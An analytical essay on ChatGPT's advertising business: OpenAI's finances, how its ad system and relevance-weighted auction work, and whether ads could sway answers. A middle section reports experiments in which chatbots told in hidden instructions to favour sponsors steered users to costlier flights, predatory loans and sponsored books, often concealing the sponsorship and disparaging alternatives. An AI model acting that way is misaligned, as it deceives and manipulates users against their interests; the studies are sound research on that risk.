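Meanwhile, OpenAI was assembling what it would need for an ad business. Simo, who joined in 2025 to run its consumer products, had previously led the Facebook app and the grocery delivery company Instacart, both of which sell advertising. In August 2025 OpenAI tried out Go in India at ₹399 a month, under $5 (Willison, 2026), which gave it a cheap plan that it could later add ads to.

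OpenAI paused its advertising plans when it issued a "code red" on 2 December 2025, an internal order to put the company's resources into improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). OpenAI announced the ads about six weeks later.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) linked the reversal to internal documents, obtained by the technology publication The Information, that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. The explanation is plausible, but Altman had never promised to keep ads out, and calling them a "last resort" left open the possibility of using them. The phrase is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's January statement that its subscription and enterprise businesses were "already strong". Either those businesses were strong enough to support free users and ads were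 not a last resort, or OpenAI was under more financial pressure than the statement suggested.

### What OpenAI earns and spends

Most figures for OpenAI's finances come from press reports of leaked documents and investor briefings, because the company is not yet listed. OpenAI discloses less itself, and its statements need careful reading. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reported that OpenAI had disclosed $20 billion in revenue for 2025. That was presumably a run rate at the end of the year, because audited accounts leaked in June put the year's revenue at $13.07 billion.

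TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) covered those accounts, as did Yang's *OpenAI财务数据* (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews. Yang wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents and that OpenAI declined to comment. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) collected reports on the third quarter of 2026. The latest forecasts come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than its business brings in.

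| Period | Revenue | Loss or cash burn | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion operating loss | Leaked accounts (Yang) |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion operating loss | Leaked accounts (Yang) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion adjusted operating loss | Press reports (Dina) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss | Press reports (Dina) |
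| 2026, forecast | $35 billion | $45 billion cash burn | Press reports (Dina) |
| 2027, forecast | $105 billion | $40 billion cash burn | Press reports (Dina) |

The adjusted losses leave out some costs. With pay in shares included, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion. The net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, also larger than the table suggests, because it included non-cash charges from OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

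The 2025 accounts complicate the claim that ads pay for free access. OpenAI spent $34 billion, of which $19.2 billion went to research and development. Everything else, including the cost of running ChatGPT, came to about $14.8 billion, and revenue covered nearly nine-tenths of that. OpenAI was therefore losing money mainly because it was developing new models, and much less because it was serving people who did not pay. OpenAI pools ad revenue with its other income. It can fairly say that ads support free users, but they support its research at least as much, as OpenAI came close to acknowledging in its February post.

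OpenAI has also promised to spend far more. Yang cited a commitment of about $600 billion for AI infrastructure by 2030. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) put OpenAI's computing commitments over the same period at $750 billion in early December. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it was in no immediate danger of running out of money. But even if all of that were cash, it would cover only about three years of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

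Raising more money has become harder. In October, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November, the run rate was still near $50 billion, almost unchanged since September, according to Radar Digital's summary of the Journal's reporting. By June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but it has since moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI also cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

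Advertising revenue is small compared with these sums. Friar said in early December that it was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is about 6% of OpenAI's overall run rate. Even if the holiday pace lasted a full year and the ads cost nothing to run, they would cover only about a fifteenth of the 2026 cash burn.

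### Other ways to pay for free users

Investors and paying customers had covered the cost of serving ChatGPT's free users for three years before ads arrived. OpenAI could have kept some kind of free tier without advertising, so its case for ads is about how generous that tier could be and who would pay for it.

A modest rise in subscriptions would have brought in as much as the ads do. A Go subscription costs $96 a year in the United States, so about 31 million more subscribers at that price, roughly 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, would match the ads' $3 billion run rate. OpenAI would need more than that, because subscribers use more computing power and people in poorer countries pay less. Those subscribers may also have been hard to find. Tangermann reported in February, in *Sam Altman Is Spiraling*, that growth in paying subscribers had slowed in key markets. By then, Altman's hope that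 the rich would pay for everyone else looked optimistic, at least for consumers.

Business customers are a better candidate. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about $13 billion at an annual rate. That increase is more than four times the ad business's December run rate. Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's renewed growth to new models, steep price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Anthropic, which has no ads and sells mostly to businesses, had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners that OpenAI counts only in part. Anthropic also has far fewer free users to support.

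Given these figures, business sales could probably have supported a large free tier, but only if OpenAI chose to spend the money that way, and it also has research and computing contracts to pay for. Ads give managers looking to cut costs less reason to tighten limits on free users, because ad income rises when those users ask more questions, while a corporate contract brings in the same amount however much they use ChatGPT. The same link gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, which is why its promise about time spent matters.

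Shopping commissions would have tied income more closely to something users want. OpenAI had already begun charging merchants a fee on each sale when it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025. But at an illustrative commission of 2%, it would need $150 billion of purchases a year to earn $3 billion. Commissions also wouldn't reduce the conflict of interest, and might make it worse, since OpenAI would be paid only when the user bought something. With a labeled ad below an answer, OpenAI is not paid directly for what the answer says.

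### The value of starting early

Hassabis objected mainly to the timing, and OpenAI's best reply is probably that an ad business takes years to build. Advertisers pay more when they can tell that an ad led to a sale, which requires measurement tools. The system choosing the ads also needs to learn from a record of past sales, which a company can collect only by running ads.

OpenAI's first months of selling ads followed this path. It began by selling them through its own staff, agencies and partners. In May it opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool, to smaller businesses. It let advertisers pay per click, and later bid for outcomes such as purchases. It also added the OpenAI Pixel, code on an advertiser's website that records what visitors do there after seeing an ad. By the end of August, ads were available in more than 40 countries, and advertisers paid for clicks or outcomes in most campaigns.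 Even so, OpenAI described itself as "still early" in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). David Dugan, the former Meta executive who had led its ad sales since April, called these the "earliest days".

Google had most of this already. It could add the Gemini app to a system that millions of advertisers knew how to use, so it lost little by waiting and could learn from OpenAI's mistakes. OpenAI was starting with no advertisers or sales records, so waiting a year would have delayed its whole ad business by a year. OpenAI was also not early by every measure, since Microsoft and Google were already earning billions from ads in AI products when it announced its plan, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026).

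Starting early also had drawbacks. Staff building an ad system were not improving the assistant, which OpenAI had made its priority in a code red only weeks before. Hassabis said Google was also putting its assistant first. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported in October that advertising had at times seemed an afterthought that year, before a burst of new products and hires from Meta. OpenAI may therefore have wasted some of its head start.

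The planned listing could also explain the timing. If OpenAI goes public in the first half of 2027, investors will have roughly a year of advertising results to examine. If it had launched ads a year later, they would have had little evidence of how much its free users are worth.

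## Whether advertisers can influence ChatGPT's answers

As OpenAI depends more on advertising, its users have to rely more on its promise that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. In October 2026, OpenAI's engineers described how the ad system works. If their description is accurate, an advertiser cannot pay to have its product inserted into an answer. Advertising revenue could still affect answers more slowly, by influencing how OpenAI trains ChatGPT and what it decides to build. The separation between ads and answers that the engineers described does not prevent this.

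### How an ad reaches the screen

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarized the engineers' account. As an invented example, suppose a user tells ChatGPT they are going camping with a friend in a small car, and a few messages later asks what to pack. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, perhaps "compact two-person tent". It also produces embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's subject, so that texts on similar subjects have similar numbers.

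The system then searches an index for ads whose numbers are close to those of the conversation. The search is approximate, so it may miss the closest match, but it is much faster than comparing the conversation with every ad.

Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, described it as a custom model that works out what a user wants over several turns. In the camping example, the model would need more than one turn because the question "what should I pack?" doesn't mention a tent or the size of the car.

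An auction, not the language model, picks the winning ad and sets the price. The system also checks candidate ads for eligibility, relevance and engagement, applies targeting and policy rules, keeps campaigns within their budgets and removes duplicates. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. If an ad gets through, ChatGPT shows it below the answer with a label, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

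The system that produces ChatGPT's answers shares no services, models or code with the ad system, so an answer appears without delay even if the ad system is slow or fails. The answering system also doesn't need any information about the ad to produce an answer.

Some outside evidence fits this description. In April, AI Beat (2026) summarized a technical analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser. Ads arrived as separate, structured objects in the same stream as the answer, between pieces of its text. The shared stream is not evidence that the same program produced both, since a server can easily merge the output of two programs. But the analysis covers only what reaches the browser, so it cannot show what information the model had when it generated the answer.

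The best source on this is Asad Awan, one of the leaders of OpenAI's ad work, who explained the design on the company's podcast when the test began. According to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the answering model has no information about which ad the user is seeing unless the user asks ChatGPT about it. The exception is reasonable, because users would be annoyed if ChatGPT could not discuss something on their screen. But once a user asks whether an advertised tent is any good, the model has information showing that the tent is sponsored, and the fairness of its reply depends on how OpenAI has trained and instructed it.

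OpenAI keeps control of all decisions about which ads to deliver when outside firms sell the ad space, as it does when it works with advertising agencies. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers use those two companies' software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads.

### What the ad system uses and what advertisers receive

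A user who turns personalization off still gets ads based on the current conversation. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the matching also still uses the ad's headline and text, the web page it leads to, and "context hints", all of which the advertiser supplies. Context hints describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which the advertiser thinks its product is relevant. They guide the matching but do not guarantee a match, and they do not work like the exact keywords that advertisers can buy in search.

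With personalization on, the system also uses what OpenAI calls "select signals from a user's broader ChatGPT experience". According to ShiftArray, a web consultancy that summarized OpenAI's documentation, these may include past chats, the user's history with ads, and ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations. A user who mentioned a new baby in March could therefore see an ad for strollers in June while asking about city parks. OpenAI said in August that the use of this wider context also depends on the user's country.

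The setting therefore limits the ad system's use of past conversations, but the system can still use the current one. A user who wants no ad system to process a conversation has to use one of the ad-free options.

Advertisers receive much less information. Their reports show how many times an ad appeared, along with clicks, spending, average prices and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). According to ShiftArray, OpenAI withholds chat logs, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations and IP addresses.

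Advertisers learn somewhat more when a user clicks an ad. The click opens the advertiser's own website, which receives the same information any website gets about a visitor, including an IP address. OpenAI also lets advertisers add tracking codes to their links, and these codes remain in the link when a user clicks. A lender could run one ad with context hints about debt and another with hints about buying a first home, and give each link its own code. The lender would then have a fair idea of what each visitor had been discussing with ChatGPT. OpenAI would still have kept its promise, because the conversation itself never left the company.

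Information also flows back to OpenAI through the Pixel on advertisers' websites, so the company can connect a conversation with a later purchase.

### A textbook auction

OpenAI says in its guide that it uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" to choose among eligible ads. The guide gives no formula and does not define relevance. Advertisers set the most they will pay per 1,000 showings or per click, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click.

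A standard textbook auction of this type works as follows, though OpenAI's may differ. Each ad receives a score:

score = bid per click × chance of a click

Suppose the maker of an expensive tent bids $4 a click, and 1% of users who see its ad would click. Its score is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. A camping shop bids only $2 a click, but 3% of users who see its ad would click, so it wins with a score of 2 × 0.03 = 0.06.

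Under the second-price rule, the shop pays just enough to match the runner-up's score, which is 0.04 / 0.03, or about $1.33 a click. OpenAI earns 3% of that, or 4 cents, each time it shows the ad. If OpenAI had ignored relevance and sold the space to the higher bidder at the lower bid, the tent maker would have paid $2 a click, and OpenAI would have earned 1% of that, or 2 cents. In this example, weighting by relevance doubles OpenAI's income and also gives the user an ad more likely to interest them.

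The shop has no reason to misstate what a click is worth to it, because the price it pays depends on the tent maker's score. If a click is worth $2 to the shop, bidding $3 would change nothing here. The higher bid would matter only against a stronger rival. If the rival's score were 0.07, for example, the shop would win but pay $2.33 for a click worth $2.

A high enough bid can still beat a more relevant ad. The tent maker's ad is a third as likely to be clicked as the shop's, so the tent maker would have to bid more than $6, three times the shop's bid, to win. A click shows only that an ad caught someone's interest, and a misleading offer may attract more clicks than an honest one. This is one reason OpenAI needs policy checks as well as an auction.

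The auction chooses among ads and doesn't change the answer. But the answer above an ad can affect how many people click on the ad, and the same arithmetic shows which answers would earn OpenAI more. Suppose the answer praises the camping shop, and the chance of a click on its ad doubles from 3% to 6%. The shop now pays 0.04 / 0.06, or 67 cents a click, and OpenAI still earns 4 cents per showing. OpenAI therefore earns nothing extra by favoring the brand that was already winning, at least until the shop raises its budget.

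If the answer instead makes the user more eager to buy a tent of any kind, and both ads' chances double, the scores become 0.08 and 0.12. The price stays at $1.33, and OpenAI earns 8 cents. In this model, OpenAI would gain more from answers that make people want to shop than from answers that praise the leading advertiser. Such answers would also be harder to object to, because advice to buy a better tent may be good advice and doesn't name an advertiser.

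### Where money could still have an effect

The design does block direct insertion, in which an advertiser pays for the answering model to mention or praise its product, because that model has no information about the ad. Insertion would also be legally risky. According to *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the US Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive advertising cover rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments. OpenAI could redesign the system, but it would have to do so deliberately, and many of its engineers would know.

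Training on ad results could bias the model itself. Companies improve chatbots partly by scoring answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score included ad clicks or later purchases, the model would gradually learn to write the kinds of answers that tend to precede them. The bias would remain even with the ad system switched off. Keeping the ad system and the chatbot in separate services and code does not prevent this, because a company can train one system on data that another has collected, and OpenAI already has the data.

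OpenAI denies that ads influence ChatGPT's answers. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quoted Awan as telling reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT. Read literally, this rules out both inserting ads into answers and training the model on ad results, and there is no evidence that it is false. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's statement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how users could trust a model if its owner had trained it to earn money from ads. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why I Deleted ChatGPT After Three Years* pointed out that users cannot inspect the training to check.

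Product choices could favor commercial conversations even if OpenAI never trains a model on clicks. Its managers decide whether ChatGPT offers to compare prices at the end of an answer, which follow-up questions it suggests, and whether engineers work on shopping or homework features. If they judge such features partly by ad revenue, ChatGPT will become more of a shopping product, though each answer may still be honest. It would be hard to call this a broken promise, and most companies with an ad business make decisions this way.

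The range of ad formats has already widened. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which lets users who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by a business. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced visual ads for image generation. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) described these as bringing ads to the processing time between prompts. Ads no longer appear only below finished answers, although OpenAI's guide still describes the format that way to advertisers.

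Sponsored Agents are the hardest to reconcile with the promise of answer independence. The promise covers what ChatGPT says, while the agent is separate and openly meant to sell. A user who knows this is in much the same position as a customer talking to a shop assistant. But the conversation happens in the same product the user consults for neutral advice, and starts one click away from that advice.

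Finally, a user may mistake a labeled ad for advice and think that ChatGPT recommended the camping shop, even if the answer itself is honest. OpenAI's design reduces this risk by visually separating the ad from the answer. The neutral introduction that a model writes for each ad might increase the risk, because its style may resemble ChatGPT's own. No design can fully prevent this mistake, because it depends on how the user interprets the ad.

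### Models with instructions to favor a sponsor

Researchers have run several experiments on chatbots that put sponsored content inside their answers. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's ads as separate from its answers, so these experiments do not measure the effect of ChatGPT's current ads. They can help judge how much would change if a company ended that separation, or if a business ran its own agent.

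In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu and colleagues had 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, act as a flight-booking assistant. Instructions hidden from the user encouraged the model to favor airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but did not require it to. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that bias toward particular brands would not distort the results.

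Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, but the differences among models of the same generation suggest that training has a large effect.

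Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off, at 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for disadvantaged users. A charitable explanation is that overpaying hurts a richer person less, but it is still odd for an assistant to recommend that someone pay double for a flight because they have a good job.

Wu and colleagues then varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

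P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c − s)/m + γrs)

Here c is the price of the cheap flight, s is the price of the sponsored one, m is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. σ converts any number into a probability. α is a model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the cost to the user, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's commission. Because the sponsored flight costs more, c − s is negative, so a larger β makes the model less likely to recommend it, especially to a poor user.

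Most models favored the sponsor from the start (high α) and favored it somewhat less when this would leave the user much worse off (positive β), but they did not reliably favor it more when it paid more (less consistent γ). In the vacuum cleaner example, by contrast, the recommendation depends on the size of the payment. These models seem to have responded mainly to the instruction itself, so a company that wrote such an instruction could get a bias out of proportion to the money involved. Wu and colleagues caution that models that nearly always recommended the sponsor had little room to favor it more when the commission rose.

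On average, models recommended the expensive flight 21.4% of the time when the user could afford only the cheap one, and 31.5% of the time when the user could afford neither.

Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest did not reliably work, and many models improved only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with that instruction, while Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning became much less likely to recommend it whatever the instruction said. A company that wants an honest assistant apparently has to test how each model responds to its instructions.

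In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models often left out relevant information. On average, they failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that brought up the sponsor's flight, and left out the flight's price in 21%. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user had asked for, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the replies, so the percentages may contain some errors.

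The remaining tests concerned services that a user did not need or would be better off without. In one, the models received a math problem and background instructions to promote study services when the user would benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Gemini 3 Pro also recommended a paid service in 31% of cases. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended its loans 71% of the time.

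The short request that overcame sponsorship in *Just Ask for a Table* came from repeating this work. It is only thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which helps careful shoppers, but harmful products were an exception, and those are where users have the most to lose.

These results don't show that OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to favor sponsors, but they do show that doing so would take little effort. A few sentences of background text biased most of these models without any retraining, and their answers rarely disclosed this to the user.

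### Whether people notice

People's choices are easy to shift in this way. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

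After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of those guesses that were right, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
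| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade produced the largest jump. Moving from a search page to a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT's current format, because that condition is the closest of the five to a labeled ad below an honest answer, although the sponsored books were still among the chatbot's own suggestions and carried no label. The five models did not differ significantly in any condition, so those that had seemed more scrupulous in the flight experiment were about as persuasive as the rest when explicitly told to persuade.

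The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without labels and only slightly lower, 55.5%, with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 percentage points. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half the participants would have chosen a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the researchers ran the labeled condition about two weeks after the unlabeled one, with newly recruited participants.

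Participants in the labeled condition may have noticed the labels despite their low detection score. A participant who saw the labels, thought the chatbot had been fair and reported no bias would have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's advice. Readers can tell from a "Sponsored" tag that somebody paid, but not which sentences the payment changed.

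The chatbots persuaded people largely by making the alternatives sound worse. They added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and gave the unsponsored books short, flat descriptions. These two tactics had the strongest association with participants choosing a sponsored book, but the models chose their own tactics, so this part of the study cannot establish cause. The chatbots rarely made things up. A user who checked the claims about the recommended book would have found most of them accurate, but would have missed the faint praise that had put them off another book.

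Whether the participants were harmed is less clear. Salvi and colleagues offered each of them a dollar in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference among conditions. The sponsored books were a random selection of popular titles, so many were probably about as good as the alternatives. A buyer steered to one of those would lose little, as with the near-equal vacuum cleaners. Inferior products might have been harder to promote, or promoting them might have done more harm.

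Trust suffered when the researchers revealed which books they had promoted. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by three in the chatbot condition without persuasion, but barely changed among those who had used the search page. People may hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a search engine, which would support Hassabis's distinction between the two. But most of those who had kept their book still did, so the effect was modest, at least for a cheap product after a session of about eleven minutes.

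*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang et al., 2024) tested personalized ads within chatbot replies more than a year before ChatGPT carried any. The ads reduced the model's performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, so users would not have noticed a drop in quality. Some participants could not tell whether a product appeared because someone had paid for it or because it was in the model's training data.

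That confusion would also make it harder for ChatGPT users to catch OpenAI breaking its promise. Well-known brands appear often in the text that models learn from, so a model may recommend them without any payment. A user who sees a big advertiser's tent in an answer can't tell whether the advertiser paid for the recommendation.

### What outsiders have checked

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the main outside study of ChatGPT's real ads, examined who receives them. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published it in August, and Communicate summarized it in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing users of different incomes and ethnic groups, and held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly three ads per 100 conversations.

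The ads were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", as OpenAI had promised, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product. This is good evidence about how the ads were displayed, but not about whether advertising changed the answers.

The study also found that accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to receive ads. The odds of receiving an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income in the neighborhood an account represented, which compounds to a drop of more than half over a difference of $50,000. The researchers could not say why, and they did not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. The simulated users' conversations may have differed, or advertisers may have targeted certain places. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to settle that question.

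Nobody appears to have published an outside audit that compares ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. Such an audit would be feasible because free users can switch ads off. An auditor could set up matching free accounts, ask the same questions with ads on and off, and count how often the answers name an advertiser's product. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less informative, because subscribers may get a different model. As in the earlier example, detecting a shift from 50% to 53% takes more than 4,000 runs of each version, so a study the size of Lurie and colleagues' could cover about fifteen questions.

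Such an audit could catch direct insertion, which OpenAI's design already appears to block. It would miss any effect of training, because both sets of accounts would be using the same trained model. An auditor could look for that effect by tracking how often successive versions of ChatGPT recommend companies that have started advertising, compared with similar companies that have not. Even this would miss a general drift toward answers that encourage shopping, since every company in the comparison would benefit. Ruling out that drift would require access to OpenAI's records of what it rewards in training.

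## Whether selling ads contradicts a belief that AGI is near

When Hassabis asked why a company expecting AGI would bother with ads, he was making an argument about what OpenAI's leaders believe. He gave it in a few sentences and left his listeners to fill in most of the steps, which are roughly these:

1. A company that expects AGI soon expects to earn far more from it than from ads.
2. Building an ad business takes effort and costs some of users' trust.
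3. A company that expected AGI soon would therefore not bother to build one.
4. OpenAI is building one, so its leaders probably do not expect AGI soon.

Altman has more or less confirmed the first step. According to Long, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he told the podcast Invest Like the Best in July 2026 that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training large models. ChatGPT's ads had reached a $3 billion run rate by December, which is 0.3% of $1 trillion.

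The third step is much harder to defend. It assumes that the money would come soon after AGI did, that OpenAI could pay its bills until then, and that its leaders were sure enough of when AGI would arrive to turn down other income.

### What OpenAI's leaders had said by January 2026

Altman had often talked as if AGI were close, though he seldom gave a date. According to TIME, he wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. His June essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, and that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights.

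The most specific date he gave was later than these phrases suggest. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he would be "very surprised" if extraordinarily capable models, able to do things people cannot, did not exist by 2030. The year 2030 is about four years after ChatGPT's first ads, long enough to build an ad business and make money from it.

Altman had also denied that AGI would change everything at once. In December 2024, Heath reported for The Verge, he guessed that AGI would arrive earlier than most people expected but would "matter much less". He expected the world to go on mostly as before, with faster growth and a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. He said this more than a year before OpenAI announced its ads, so it was not an excuse for them. If he meant it, he could have expected AGI within a year or two and still thought ads would be worth having for much longer.

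Hassabis and Altman also meant different things by AGI. Hassabis's AGI has to match the greatest scientists and artists, and a company that owned such a system might well find advertising a waste of time. Altman had suggested that the field had more or less passed AGI already, while OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so AGI in his weaker sense clearly does not make ad money unnecessary. Hassabis's argument works better against Altman's statement that superintelligence is close, though "close" could mean two years or ten.

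### Why a company that expects AGI might still sell ads

The simplest reply is that OpenAI has to pay for AGI before it can earn anything from it. Ads have turned out to cover only a small part of the company's spending, but in January its leaders could reasonably have hoped for more. A company certain of future trillions could borrow against them instead of selling ads only if lenders and investors shared its certainty, and OpenAI has had trouble raising as much as it wanted. Its need for cash is therefore better evidence about investors' beliefs than about Altman's.

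Hassabis himself told Heath that OpenAI might feel it needed more revenue, and this explanation for the ads undercuts his argument about AGI. A company short of money will sell ads whatever its leaders think about AGI, so the more likely it is that OpenAI needed the money, the less its ads reveal about its forecasts.

A version of the same reply is that OpenAI wants ad revenue to show investors before its planned stock market listing. Most investors will not pay for a forecast of AGI, but they can value a growing ad business. However, owners who expected a windfall from AGI in 2027 would be reluctant to sell part of the company earlier that year at a price based on advertising. The plan to do so suggests that OpenAI's leaders are unsure when AGI will arrive or cannot wait for the money.

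If they are unsure, ads make sense as a hedge. Suppose an ad business costs 1 to build. It will earn 10 if AGI is slow to arrive and nothing if AGI arrives quickly. A company that puts the chance of quick AGI at p should build the business when

10 × (1 − p) > 1

which is true for any p below 90%. A company that was 80% sure of quick AGI would still build it. Now suppose ads also cost the company 2 in lost trust, whenever AGI arrives. The total cost is then 3 and the threshold drops to 70%, so the same company would not build it. The figures are invented, but they connect Hassabis's two objections. The more harm ads do to trust, the more a decision to sell them reveals about a company's doubts. If they do little harm, as OpenAI maintains, they are a cheap hedge and reveal very little.

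Altman has said OpenAI hedged in almost this way. He told Invest Like the Best that in early 2025 the company worried that its revenue might not keep up with the computing power it was buying. It started several lines of business, including consumer apps and media, partly to use its chips if sales were slow. In July he thought this sounded absurd in hindsight, because the industry's revenue had grown so steeply. OpenAI's own growth then fell short of its expectations in the autumn, so the caution looks more sensible now than it did to him in July.

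Long does not list ads among these hedges. OpenAI later narrowed its focus and abandoned video generation, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, but it kept expanding its ads. Hedging may explain why OpenAI started selling ads, but by the summer it evidently had other reasons to want the ad business too.

OpenAI's official reason for selling ads is to support free access. A company that wants AGI to reach people who cannot pay has a reason to prefer ads to tighter limits on free use, whether it expects AGI in two years or twenty. But this does not explain why OpenAI could not delay ads. It had run a free tier for three years on investors' money. If its leaders had been confident of enormous income by 2028, they could have asked investors to pay for free users a little longer and avoided the risk to users' trust.

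OpenAI could also say that ads need not slow down research because different people work on them. A sales executive hired from Meta, for example, would not otherwise be training models. This is largely true of salespeople but less true of engineers, managers and chips. OpenAI chooses its ads with language models, which need the same kind of hardware as everything else it runs. When it wanted to improve ChatGPT quickly in December 2025, it paused its work on ads, which it would have had no reason to do if the two did not compete for resources. Still, using separate salespeople does reduce the diversion of resources in the second step of Hassabis's argument, and a project that diverts less is weaker evidence about what OpenAI expects.

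### How much the ads can reveal

These replies weaken the argument, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Imagine 100 companies in OpenAI's position, 50 with leaders who expect AGI soon and 50 with leaders who do not. Suppose that 90% of the second group sell ads, since they have little reason to hold back.

Someone who finds the replies convincing might think that 70% of the companies expecting AGI soon would sell ads too. Then 35 of those companies and 45 of the others would sell ads, so 35 of the 80 companies selling ads, or about 44%, would expect AGI soon. Learning that OpenAI sells ads would then lower the estimated chance that it expects AGI soon only from 50% to 44%.

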